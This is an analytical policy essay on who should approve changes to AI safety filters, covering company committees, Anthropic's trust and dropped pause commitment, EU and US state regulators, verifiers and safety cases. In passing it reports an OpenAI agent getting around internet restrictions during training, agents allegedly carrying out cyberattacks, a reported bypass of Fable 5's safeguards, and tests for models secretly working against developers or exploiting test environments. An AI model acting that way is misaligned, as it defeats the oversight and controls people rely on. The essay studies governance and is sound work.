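The stronger check is the board's Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI (2024) announced it, its leaders included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who would therefore help oversee decisions he was responsible for. Four months later the company reorganised it as an independent committee under Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, and left Altman out. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the new committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety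 concerns.

The committee's formal powers have since grown. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general that lets the committee require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business and can appoint or remove any of its directors. Other developers may set up similar committees, since the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 includes one, according to the Associated Press.

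On paper, this committee meets more of the requirements than the advisory group does. Kolter sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, is a non-voting observer on the company's board and has evaluated advanced models for the US government, according to the OpenAI Foundation. But many of the foundation's other directors sit on both boards, and Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also owns 26% of the business, so it would share the loss of revenue from a delay.

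The committee's evidence is another weak point. Company leadership briefs it on the safety evaluations for major releases, so leadership and the committee could easily make the same mistake. The committee does have regular contact with the safety teams, which helps if those teams feel free to contradict their managers. Its main power is to intervene, so a release goes ahead unless the committee acts. A change that weakens a safeguard should go ahead only if the committee approves it.

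It isn't clear how often either body has to be involved. In November 2026 OpenAI described three stages in a model's life: research, use by employees, and release to outsiders. It requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, but says only that the resulting determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee.

The 2025 framework is firmer about releases, requiring that a report on every model it covers go to the advisory group before deployment. The two documents may be compatible, since the November description also includes training and internal use, and "may" could be loose drafting. But a manager in a hurry could quote that sentence as a reason to skip the group. The company could fix this by listing the decisions that must go to the group.

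The framework doesn't clearly cover changes to existing safeguards. Its examples of deployments that need review are mostly new models, powerful agents and updates with unexpected gains in ability. They also include significant changes in how the company deploys a model, if these make the existing safeguards report "no longer reasonably applicable". A replacement biology filter might qualify, but someone would first have to conclude that the old report no longer applies. The filter's proposer has little reason to suggest this, because they believe the filter is an improvement. The advisory group decides whether unclear cases are covered, but only if someone raises them. OpenAI also promises to re-examine safeguards when it finds evidence that they aren't working as expected, but this would catch a bad filter only after it was installed.

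As with releases, the advisory group recommends changes to the framework and leadership decides on them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to satisfy Californian and European law, has its own procedure. Senior officials and the advisory group may propose updates, and the legal department oversees the process and determines which updates the document needs. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and the company publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update.

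This kind of oversight is weaker than approval, and the public may not learn that a safeguard has been weakened until after the change takes effect. In 2024 the company said the committee would approve a planned framework with success criteria for model launches. The company may not have been referring to either of the present documents, but its promise of approval set a better standard. OpenAI's rewrite of the *Preparedness Framework* may still change these arrangements.

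Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, when a model comes close to a dangerous ability, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Compliance Council review and approve the plan for dealing with it. The framework lists these councils as examples, so a reader can't tell which one would make the final decision on a particular filter.

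### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a Responsible Scaling Officer made sure the company followed the policy. The officer and the chief executive decided whether safeguards met the required standard. They also proposed changes to the policy, which the board approved after consulting the company's trust. If Anthropic couldn't install a required safeguard immediately, it had to reduce the interim risk to "acceptable levels", which left much to the judgment of whoever assessed the risk.

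Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, added a stricter rule for decisions to go ahead that rest partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger Anthropic's models add to what other companies' models already make possible. Both the board and the trust must approve any such decision, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which assess both the marginal risk and the overall risk from its models.

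This is a real second approval where the company will be most tempted to go easy on itself, because it could justify almost any weakening by saying that rivals already allow it. But the two approvers aren't independent. The trust chooses most of the board, and both presumably rely on the same Risk Report, which the company writes. The trust would be a stronger check if it commissioned some tests of its own.

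Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that allows directors to weigh a public mission and the interests of people affected by the company against shareholders' profits, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic argued in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this was insufficient because the form doesn't make directors accountable to the public. It therefore gave a special class of shares to a trust whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company.

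When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it kept this structure. The trustees can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Public investors get one vote per share but can't outvote the founders or choose the board's majority. The structure protects the company fairly well against shareholders who want looser safeguards, but less well against founders who want them.

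The trust's power is also too blunt for judging filters. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't directly dismiss the chief executive. If the trustees thought a safeguard change reckless, they would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them, and the new directors would then have to overrule or remove the chief executive. Meanwhile, the filter would probably be in use. Outside the cases where version 3.0 requires its approval, the trust's role is mainly to help choose the directors, who then choose who decides.

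The share prospectus doesn't make clear who that decider is. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board on questions such as whether to release a dangerous model. The board does have a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have run large organisations or held senior posts in one, but they will probably depend on Anthropic's staff to interpret a classifier's test results.

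Because one shareholder, the trust, elects most of the board, stock exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. She is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister.

Critics doubt that the trust would resist the founders in a serious dispute. The founders helped select the first trustees, and Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the blogger thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. In 2023, a commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit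 Trust* predicted that the trust wouldn't be a meaningful check in practice.

These doubts are reasonable, though nobody can settle them until the trustees and founders disagree in public about something important. The trustees could make their position more credible by publishing their reasons, and the objections they considered, whenever they approve a decision that rests on marginal risk.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

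The best-known test of a board's authority over an AI company came on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The dispute had little to do with safeguards. Employees protested, and investors pressed for his return. Four days after his dismissal he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

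There is only weak evidence that this was a safety board losing to a commercial company, as later accounts often describe it. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about AI safety, and Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute what happened. So we can't infer from the episode whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate in 2023, or whether Altman wanted to weaken them.

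The directors had the legal authority to dismiss the chief executive and used it, but they couldn't make the decision last once employees and investors refused to accept it. A decider who refuses a popular change may face the same pressure on a smaller scale. Several hundred engineers may have worked on the product, and some of them will know the decider personally.

Dismissing a chief executive is also a drastic way to stop a bad decision, and a board with no other tool would hardly ever use it in a dispute over a filter. The power to hold one release or reject one candidate is much easier to use. If a decider has refused a dozen small changes and explained each refusal, staff will see the next refusal as routine. This is a good reason to prefer the present powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to those of the 2023 board, and a reason to worry that Anthropic's trust still acts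 mainly by replacing directors.

OpenAI has recently shown that it can hold back its own models. Its November 2026 description cites GPT-6.1 Astra, which needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. That costly decision deserves credit, but it appears to have been made by the company as a whole, so it doesn't show what would happen if the committee wanted to stop a release and leadership didn't.

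### The pause that Anthropic gave up

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, sorted models into safety levels, each with its own required protections. Anthropic said this implicitly required it to pause training more powerful models if it scaled faster than it could comply with the safety procedures. Pausing was therefore the default when safeguards were missing.

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company offered more disclosure instead. GovAI explains that the Risk Reports let Anthropic signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

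The company argues that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the most powerful models will come from companies with weaker safeguards, and the careful developer will have less influence over what happens next. Anthropic took a similar position in its prospectus. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Another possible argument is that leaving in place a promise the company no longer intended to keep would have misled people who relied on it, so it was better to withdraw it openly.

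Thezvi replies that the prospectus plays down both the danger and how much Anthropic is willing to give up for safety. A commitment to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and it would hurt most when rivals are close. The new condition removes the commitment in that case, because Anthropic will pause only if it has a significant lead. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is, at a time when it has strong reasons to continue. If several leading companies adopt the same condition, at most one of them can be far ahead, so in a close race none of them will pause.

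Both sides have a case, because whether a lone pause would make the world safer depends on how rivals would respond, and nobody has good evidence about that. But the argument from competition is much weaker for most changes to safeguards. Keeping a biology filter for another two weeks while someone tests category 10 doesn't give a rival the lead. A company shouldn't be able to cite the global race as an excuse for skipping an ordinary test.

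The change shows how little a written commitment binds a company that can amend it. Under the 2025 policy, the company needed the board's approval to drop the pause and had to consult the trust. The directors and trustees may have examined the argument closely and agreed with it, in which case the check worked as designed, or they may have deferred to management. Outsiders can't tell which happened unless the approvers give their own reasons.

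OpenAI sets tighter conditions for lowering its safeguards in response to a rival. Besides judging that overall risk won't meaningfully increase, the company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. If every developer followed that last condition, no two could undercut each other. But one developer that ignores it can still lead the others to lower their safeguards almost to its own level.

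A company that wants its commitments to last could make them harder to withdraw than to adopt. It could publish a proposal to weaken its framework 60 days before the change takes effect, and require the consent of a body that management doesn't appoint. If the change depends on what competitors are doing, the company should write down in advance what evidence would count and ask someone without a stake in the launch to assess it. At Anthropic, the trust could assess that evidence, since it already has to approve decisions that rest on marginal risk.

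## Giving an outside body power over changes

All the decision-makers described so far got their positions from the company or from people it helped choose. A regulator or a licensed testing firm could take over some of their power, and governments claimed much more of it during 2026. But none of the main arrangements in Europe or the United States gives an outside body a standing right to approve or refuse individual safeguard changes before the developer installs them.

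### Six powers

Announcements tend to call every arrangement "oversight", which hides large differences. The biology filter from the invented example makes them easier to see.

| Power | What the outside body could do about the new filter | Nearest example at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| To be told | Receive a notice of the change, or a report after it fails | Incident reports to California, and to Illinois from 2027 |
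| To inspect | Test both filters and read the company's results | European Commission; annual audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| To certify | State publicly that the candidate meets a standard | California's verification organisations, once the state designates some |
| To veto beforehand | Keep the old filter in place until the evidence is good enough | None |
| To order a reversal | Make the company restore the old filter | European Commission, after an evaluation |
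| To shut down | Take the whole model out of use | European Commission; US Commerce Department, through export controls |

The powers lower in the table aren't always more useful. A regulator will rarely withdraw a model used by millions of people because one category of one filter got worse. A veto is easier to use because it leaves the old filter in place.

A veto can also stop a bad change before anyone is exposed to it. Suppose the new filter receives 200 harmful category 10 requests a week and misses 9% of them, where the old one missed 4%, so ten more get through each week. If a regulator needs eight weeks to notice the problem and order a reversal, 80 more harmful requests will have passed the filter, and reversing the change can't undo any answers the model gave.

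### What the European Commission can do

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the adaptable models behind chatbots and agents. It can demand documents from a provider (Article 91). It can also evaluate the model itself, including through its source code, if the documents aren't enough to tell whether the provider is complying or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk (Article 92). It can then request that the provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). A provider that ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

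These are serious powers, but the Commission uses them on a model already on the market. It can request measures against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk at EU level. A modest loss in category 10 might not qualify, and the company can install the filter in the meantime without anyone's permission.

Before making a request, the Commission can open a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. In principle, a provider could commit to keep a particular filter until the Commission had seen test results for its replacement. That would give the Commission something close to a veto, though only over that provider and after a risk had come to the Commission's attention.

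### California and Illinois

California's main AI safety law, SB 53, relies mostly on disclosure. It set up a channel for companies and the public to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, with civil penalties that the attorney general enforces (Governor of California, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, explains that companies have most of the expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government checks their claims. This is a sensible way for legislators to learn what to require, but it leaves the decision on a new filter entirely with the company.

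SB 813, signed in September 2026, lets California designate testers called independent verification organisations. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating them and the procedures for removing those with conflicts of interest or poor standards. The law expressly does not require an assessment to develop or operate an AI system, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. A more ambitious draft from January 2026 would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

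A developer may still want a certificate, because an audit to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm. But certificates for AI systems go out of date quickly. If a verifier tests the biology filter in January and the company retrains it in March, the certificate describes a filter no longer in use. To be worth much, a certificate would have to cover each candidate version, or a plan for changes declared in advance.

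A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law. They can't audit a company if they have an interest likely to impair their independence, and they can't negotiate for a job there while working on the audit. An earlier draft, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes alongside the final summary, would have made them wait 12 months before joining the company. The final version apparently lets them join as soon as the audit ends.

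Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and it also made audits compulsory. From 2028, any frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party to check its compliance annually, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. A draft of California's SB 53 also included annual audits, according to a 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly, but the final law does not.

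An annual audit suits a written policy better than a filter. A company that retrains its filter every two weeks will go through 26 versions between audits. The auditor also checks compliance with the company's own safety framework, so a company that loosens the framework first and then the filter might pass. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. The EU's maximum for the same company would be at least fifteen times as high.

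The Illinois law does require something close to advance notice. Developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). But publishing a report isn't asking permission, and adding a filter around an unchanged model may not count as modifying it. If the filter then fails badly, the state should hear quickly, because the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

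### What California may do next

On 18 November 2026 California published recommendations that go much further. The state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would license the verifiers and could revoke their licences. The verifiers would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident instead of the current 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

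The proposal that attracted the most attention is an emergency shutdown power, which UA.News describes in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. To order a shutdown, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control of the system. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

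If a bad new filter made a model dangerous, the requirement to use the least restrictive measure would favor an order to restore the old filter, and the state could keep the shutdown in reserve. Developers would need to have kept a working copy of the previous version.

Even under this plan, a company could presumably make an ordinary change to a filter without asking the state first, unless the eventual standards required it. The plan also isn't law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, argues that California can act before Congress does and that the companies can't move all their researchers out of the state within months. He thinks a court challenge is a bigger risk than Congress overriding the rules.

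### Promises and improvisation in Washington

The federal government has mostly relied on companies' promises. Under the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the results. The National Law Review notes that the accord provides for no penalty or supervising agency. A company could ignore a damning audit without breaking the law. The accord also leaves open who counts as independent, what they must test, and whether anyone will publish the findings.

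Still, the accord has had some effect. According to ITPro, OpenAI says its agreements with four outside evaluators support its commitments under the accord. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. These inspections are useful, but they take place at the company's invitation.

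The nearest thing to outside approval of a safeguard change came through export controls. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and its more powerful relative Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered that no foreign person could use either model without an export licence. The government was concerned about a way round Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon had reportedly found. Anthropic thought the flaw was narrow, but it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

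Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported behaviour in more than 99% of cases, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *Trump Administration Lifts Anthropic AI Restrictions After New Security Safeguard*. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (NDTV Profit, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the order. Bove (2026) calls this a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

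An outside body used export controls, which were designed for another purpose, to keep a model out of use until the developer had strengthened a safeguard. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. When the controls ended, neither side gave details of the technical changes. The 99% figure covers only the behaviour that started the dispute.

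Commerce also approved the model's return, but that approval didn't amount to judging later changes to its safeguards. Anthropic planned to keep refining the classifier over the following weeks because it was catching routine coding tasks, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*. An outside judge would particularly want to see a filter being narrowed to reduce false alarms, yet this change apparently needed no further approval. Anthropic did promise to give the government early access to future models and safety measures for evaluation.

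The White House had intervened less formally in the spring, when it asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to an earlier Mythos model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific authority to block a deployment and no stated threshold for doing so. In theory Anthropic could have refused, but that would have worsened an already poor relationship.

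### Why an outside veto makes sense

A company that approves a bad change doesn't bear most of the harm. Suppose a looser filter would earn it $10 million but raise the chance of a $50 billion disaster by one in a thousand. The expected harm is $50 million, so the change is a bad idea. But if the company could pay at most $2 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is only $2 million. An honest, rational board might therefore approve the change for an expected gain of $8 million.

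Lawsuits reduce this problem but don't remove it. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks that its agents had carried out. He alleges that the break-in at Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and he blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations. If he wins, other developers will have a reason to be more careful, but the judgment will come long after the attacks. A court also can't collect more than a company has, and after an attack with a biological weapon it might be impossible to show which filter had let the crucial request through.

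Other industries don't leave this judgment to the seller. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) gives the example of drug companies, which must run their clinical trials under a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic held back Mythos from general release without any law requiring it, which defenders of the present system could cite. Hatheway accepts that people see this as an attempt to be responsible, but objects that the public then depends on the discretion of a few executives. She also argues that outside review of a model "without consequence" isn't meaningful oversight.

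### Why it might work badly

How well a veto works depends on the people who exercise it. In the United States the obvious candidate would be CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

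The shortage of experts goes beyond one office. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, describes what happens when officials with little experience of frontier AI control releases. He writes that nobody, including the officials, knew what a company had to do to get permission, so the safe answer to every request was no. Ball isn't a neutral witness, because OpenAI had just limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But his point about unknown requirements doesn't depend on who makes it, and he agrees that the danger is serious enough for the government to act.

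An outside reviewer doesn't have to know as much as the people who built the filter. The proposer bears the burden of proof, so the reviewer needs to judge whether the tests rule out too large a loss and to order a few more. The work doesn't require a huge agency either. Suppose five developers each submit 20 changes a year that need prior approval, and each review takes three people two weeks. That comes to 600 person-weeks a year, or about 13 full-time reviewers, who would cost roughly $4 million a year at $300,000 each. Recruiting 13 qualified people who don't already work for a developer would be harder than finding the money.

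Delay is also a fair objection. If an agency had spent three more months reviewing Anthropic's August biology update, patients and clinicians would have waited that much longer for useful answers. The Fable 5 case took 19 days with a cabinet secretary involved, and an ordinary filter won't get that attention. Sorting the changes reduces the problem, because only those that need prior approval would go to the agency. The remaining delay would fall on changes that might reduce protection, where some delay is worthwhile.

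Political pressure is harder to deal with. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the centre will soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Others hope being closer to the president will bring it more money and influence. Both could happen, and even with more money, a centre whose findings depend on politics would be a poor judge of a filter.

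Industry could also capture the regulator without anyone behaving corruptly. SB 813 requires the state to convene working groups on standards that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers have knowledge the state needs, but they will naturally favour tests that their own systems pass. BSA, a software industry association, warned that the bill could privilege particular methods and benchmarks before the field had matured. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends against creating any regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. A small developer might not survive a veto that would set a large one back by a month.

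There are so few experts that the same people keep appearing on different sides. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one member of its writing group has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, but a state reviewer who may want a job at a developer in two years has a reason not to make enemies there. The 12-month wait that California dropped from AB 1405 would have modestly reduced the same problem among auditors.

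### Verifiers who need the developer's business

Governments short of experts are tempted to leave testing to private firms, which then compete for business from the developers they are supposed to judge. SB 813 lets verifiers accept payment at market rates from the company they assess, so long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, but the developer can still hire a different verifier the next year. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so they can keep working with them. METR is a nonprofit, and a firm with shareholders would presumably feel more pressure.

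Competition also lets a developer shop for a favourable verdict, even if every verifier is honest. Suppose each one wrongly passes a harmful change 10% of the time, independently of the others. A company that asks one verifier has a 10% chance of getting its bad filter through. If it can ask five and publish only a favourable report, the chance that at least one will pass the filter is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

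Requiring two approvals reduces mistakes, as the calculation for internal reviewers showed, but letting the proposer pick the best of several verdicts increases them. A company that uses private verifiers should therefore register each test in advance and disclose every result, including those from verifiers it later dropped.

California's November recommendations go further, suggesting that state officials consider choosing which auditor carries out each evaluation. A verifier that doesn't depend on the developer for its next contract is freer to be strict. But it will depend on the state, and could start reporting whatever officials want to hear. Assigning qualified verifiers at random would weaken that influence too, provided there are enough of them. The field is so specialised that only two or three firms may be able to test a biology filter properly, and one of them may have helped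 to design it.

The state could also retest a sample of the changes that verifiers have passed, and suspend a verifier if the retests contradict its results. Without such checks, a lenient verifier gains repeat business immediately, while the harm from a bad approval may appear years later or never be traced to the verifier.

### When the government wants less protection

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on keeping two restrictions, against mass surveillance of Americans and against fully autonomous weapons. These restrictions are safeguards because they prevent certain uses of the system, and the customer asking to remove them was also part of the government. The argument for an outside veto depends on the outsider being more cautious than the company, which was not the case in this dispute.

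The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations go ahead. This argument has some merit, since voters can remove a government but have no say over Anthropic's management. Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers didn't foresee. It was also declining to sell a particular service, as companies often do.

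The department could simply have bought from another supplier, but in March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation generally reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged it in two courts. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction pausing the designation. In the other, narrower case, a federal appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to grant a stay, finding that the company had "not satisfied the stringent requirements". Both rulings concern what happens while the cases continue, so neither decides who was right. The litigation was still ongoing in early July.

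Within four months, the same administration punished Anthropic for keeping one safeguard and shut down its models because another was too weak. Each decision might be defensible by itself, but a company that gives the government general control over its safeguards can't assume that the government will use that control to strengthen them. A change of president could also reverse the government's policy again.

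An outside body should therefore be able to refuse a change that weakens protection against severe harm, but not to order one. A department that wanted a restriction removed would have to make its case to the company's decider like any other proposer. If legislators thought the company was being unreasonable, they could pass a law, which at least requires a public debate.

This would leave the outside body unable to correct a filter that blocks too much, and the scientists and patients who suffer from over-refusal might reasonably complain. But the developer has a strong financial reason to reduce over-refusal, because it loses money whenever it turns away a legitimate customer, while nobody has a comparable financial reason to defend category 10.

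An official could still abuse a one-way veto by holding up a harmless change until the company conceded something else. To limit this, the law should list the permitted grounds for refusal, require written reasons within a fixed time, and allow a quick appeal to a court. For the biology filter, the official might write that the tests don't rule out an unacceptable rise in category 10. The company could respond with more evidence, and a judge could check whether the refusal concerned the filter.

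## Stating in advance what a change will and will not alter

Whoever judges a change can only check it against what the proposer promised, so the proposer should put the promise in writing before the work starts. A description written afterwards tends to fit the results, even if nobody means to cheat, because people describe a project by what it achieved.

### What to file

A proposal for the biology filter could fit on two pages and needs eight entries.

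| Entry | Example | What a proposer could do if it came later |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw to fix | The filter blocks 1% of legitimate requests, mostly from clinicians | Present any improvement that turned up as the goal |
| Threat assumed | A novice with an ordinary account who spends a day trying published jailbreaks | Dismiss whichever attackers got through as unrealistic |
| Current version | The exact filter, its threshold, the system prompt and the model behind it | Compare the candidate with an older, weaker version |
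| Declared scope | Questions about diagnosis and treatment that don't ask for laboratory methods | Redraw the scope around whatever changed |
| Categories and tolerances | Ten categories of harm; the miss rate may rise by one point at most in each | Merge a bad category with good ones, or forgive the loss |
| Test plan | Who writes the test requests, how many, what counts as a miss, and when testing stops | Stop as soon as the results look good |
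| Known costs | Slightly slower answers, and more work for the monitoring team | Call an unwelcome cost unforeseeable |
| Way back | The old filter stays ready for 90 days, and a named person can restore it | Discover after an accident that nobody can restore it |

The categories are especially easy to adjust. In the invented example, the miss rate rises from 4% to 9% in category 10 and falls to 2% in every other category. If the proposer merges category 10 with three others of the same size, the merged miss rate is (9 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4, or 3.75%, so a five-point increase in misses appears as a slight improvement. There may be a good scientific reason for grouping those four categories, but the verifier cannot tell a good reason from a convenient one unless the proposer gave it before the results existed.

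The entry on reversing the change should name a person as well as a procedure. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI of what three leading developers had disclosed about their internal controls. The researchers found a named role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but none that would withdraw it. Someone inside the company may do that job without it being disclosed, but the staff on duty need to know who it is at any hour.

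Proposers may reasonably object that they can't define the scope until they have experimented. They can train rough versions first, as long as they file the proposal before training the real candidate and never use the verifier's test requests. They can also amend the proposal during the work if they date and explain each change. Once the results are in, a proposer who wants a different scope should file a new proposal and be tested on new requests, because they now know which scope would pass. For a filter that the company retrains every two weeks, a single approved plan, like the ones for medical devices, can supply most of the proposal's entries for every retraining.

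### Arguing that the whole system is safe

A proposal covers one change, but whoever decides on it also needs to know whether the system will be safe enough with that change installed. Other industries answer this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

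A safety case starts with a claim, such as "a novice can't get real help with a biological weapon from this product". That claim rests on narrower ones, for example that the filter stops 96% of such requests and that the model refuses 90% of those that get through. Each narrower claim needs evidence, and the author has to state the assumptions, including that the two layers fail independently. A critic can then attack a particular step rather than argue with a general impression of safety.

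*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal to bring the method to AI, asked developers to explain why their systems were safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. It counted applying safeguards as part of development, so work on a new filter would also need a safety argument.

OpenAI took up the idea in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, about a week after one of its agents got around the company's internet restrictions during training. OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

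The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should clean up training data, penalise models that exploit their test environments, and track whether models can detect that they are being tested. They should also use versions of the model from the training run to attack their own sandboxes, and keep uneditable records of agents' actions.

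Some of the operational rules would also suit safeguard changes. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from a Chinese technology site, explains that several senior managers should review the safety case and that each should be able to veto the training run. This is stricter than OpenAI's arrangement for releases, where the Safety Advisory Group only advises. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data, so that they can undo its effects. Rolling back a filter requires the same kind of record. If the company has used a new filter's verdicts to train a second filter, restoring the original won't remove the mistakes that the second filter has learned.

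OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. An aircraft engineer can calculate the load on a wing from well-understood physics and compare the answer with decades of accident records. No comparable theory supports the claim that a filter stops 96% of harmful requests. That figure comes from testing the filter on a set of requests, and it may not hold for the next model or attacker.

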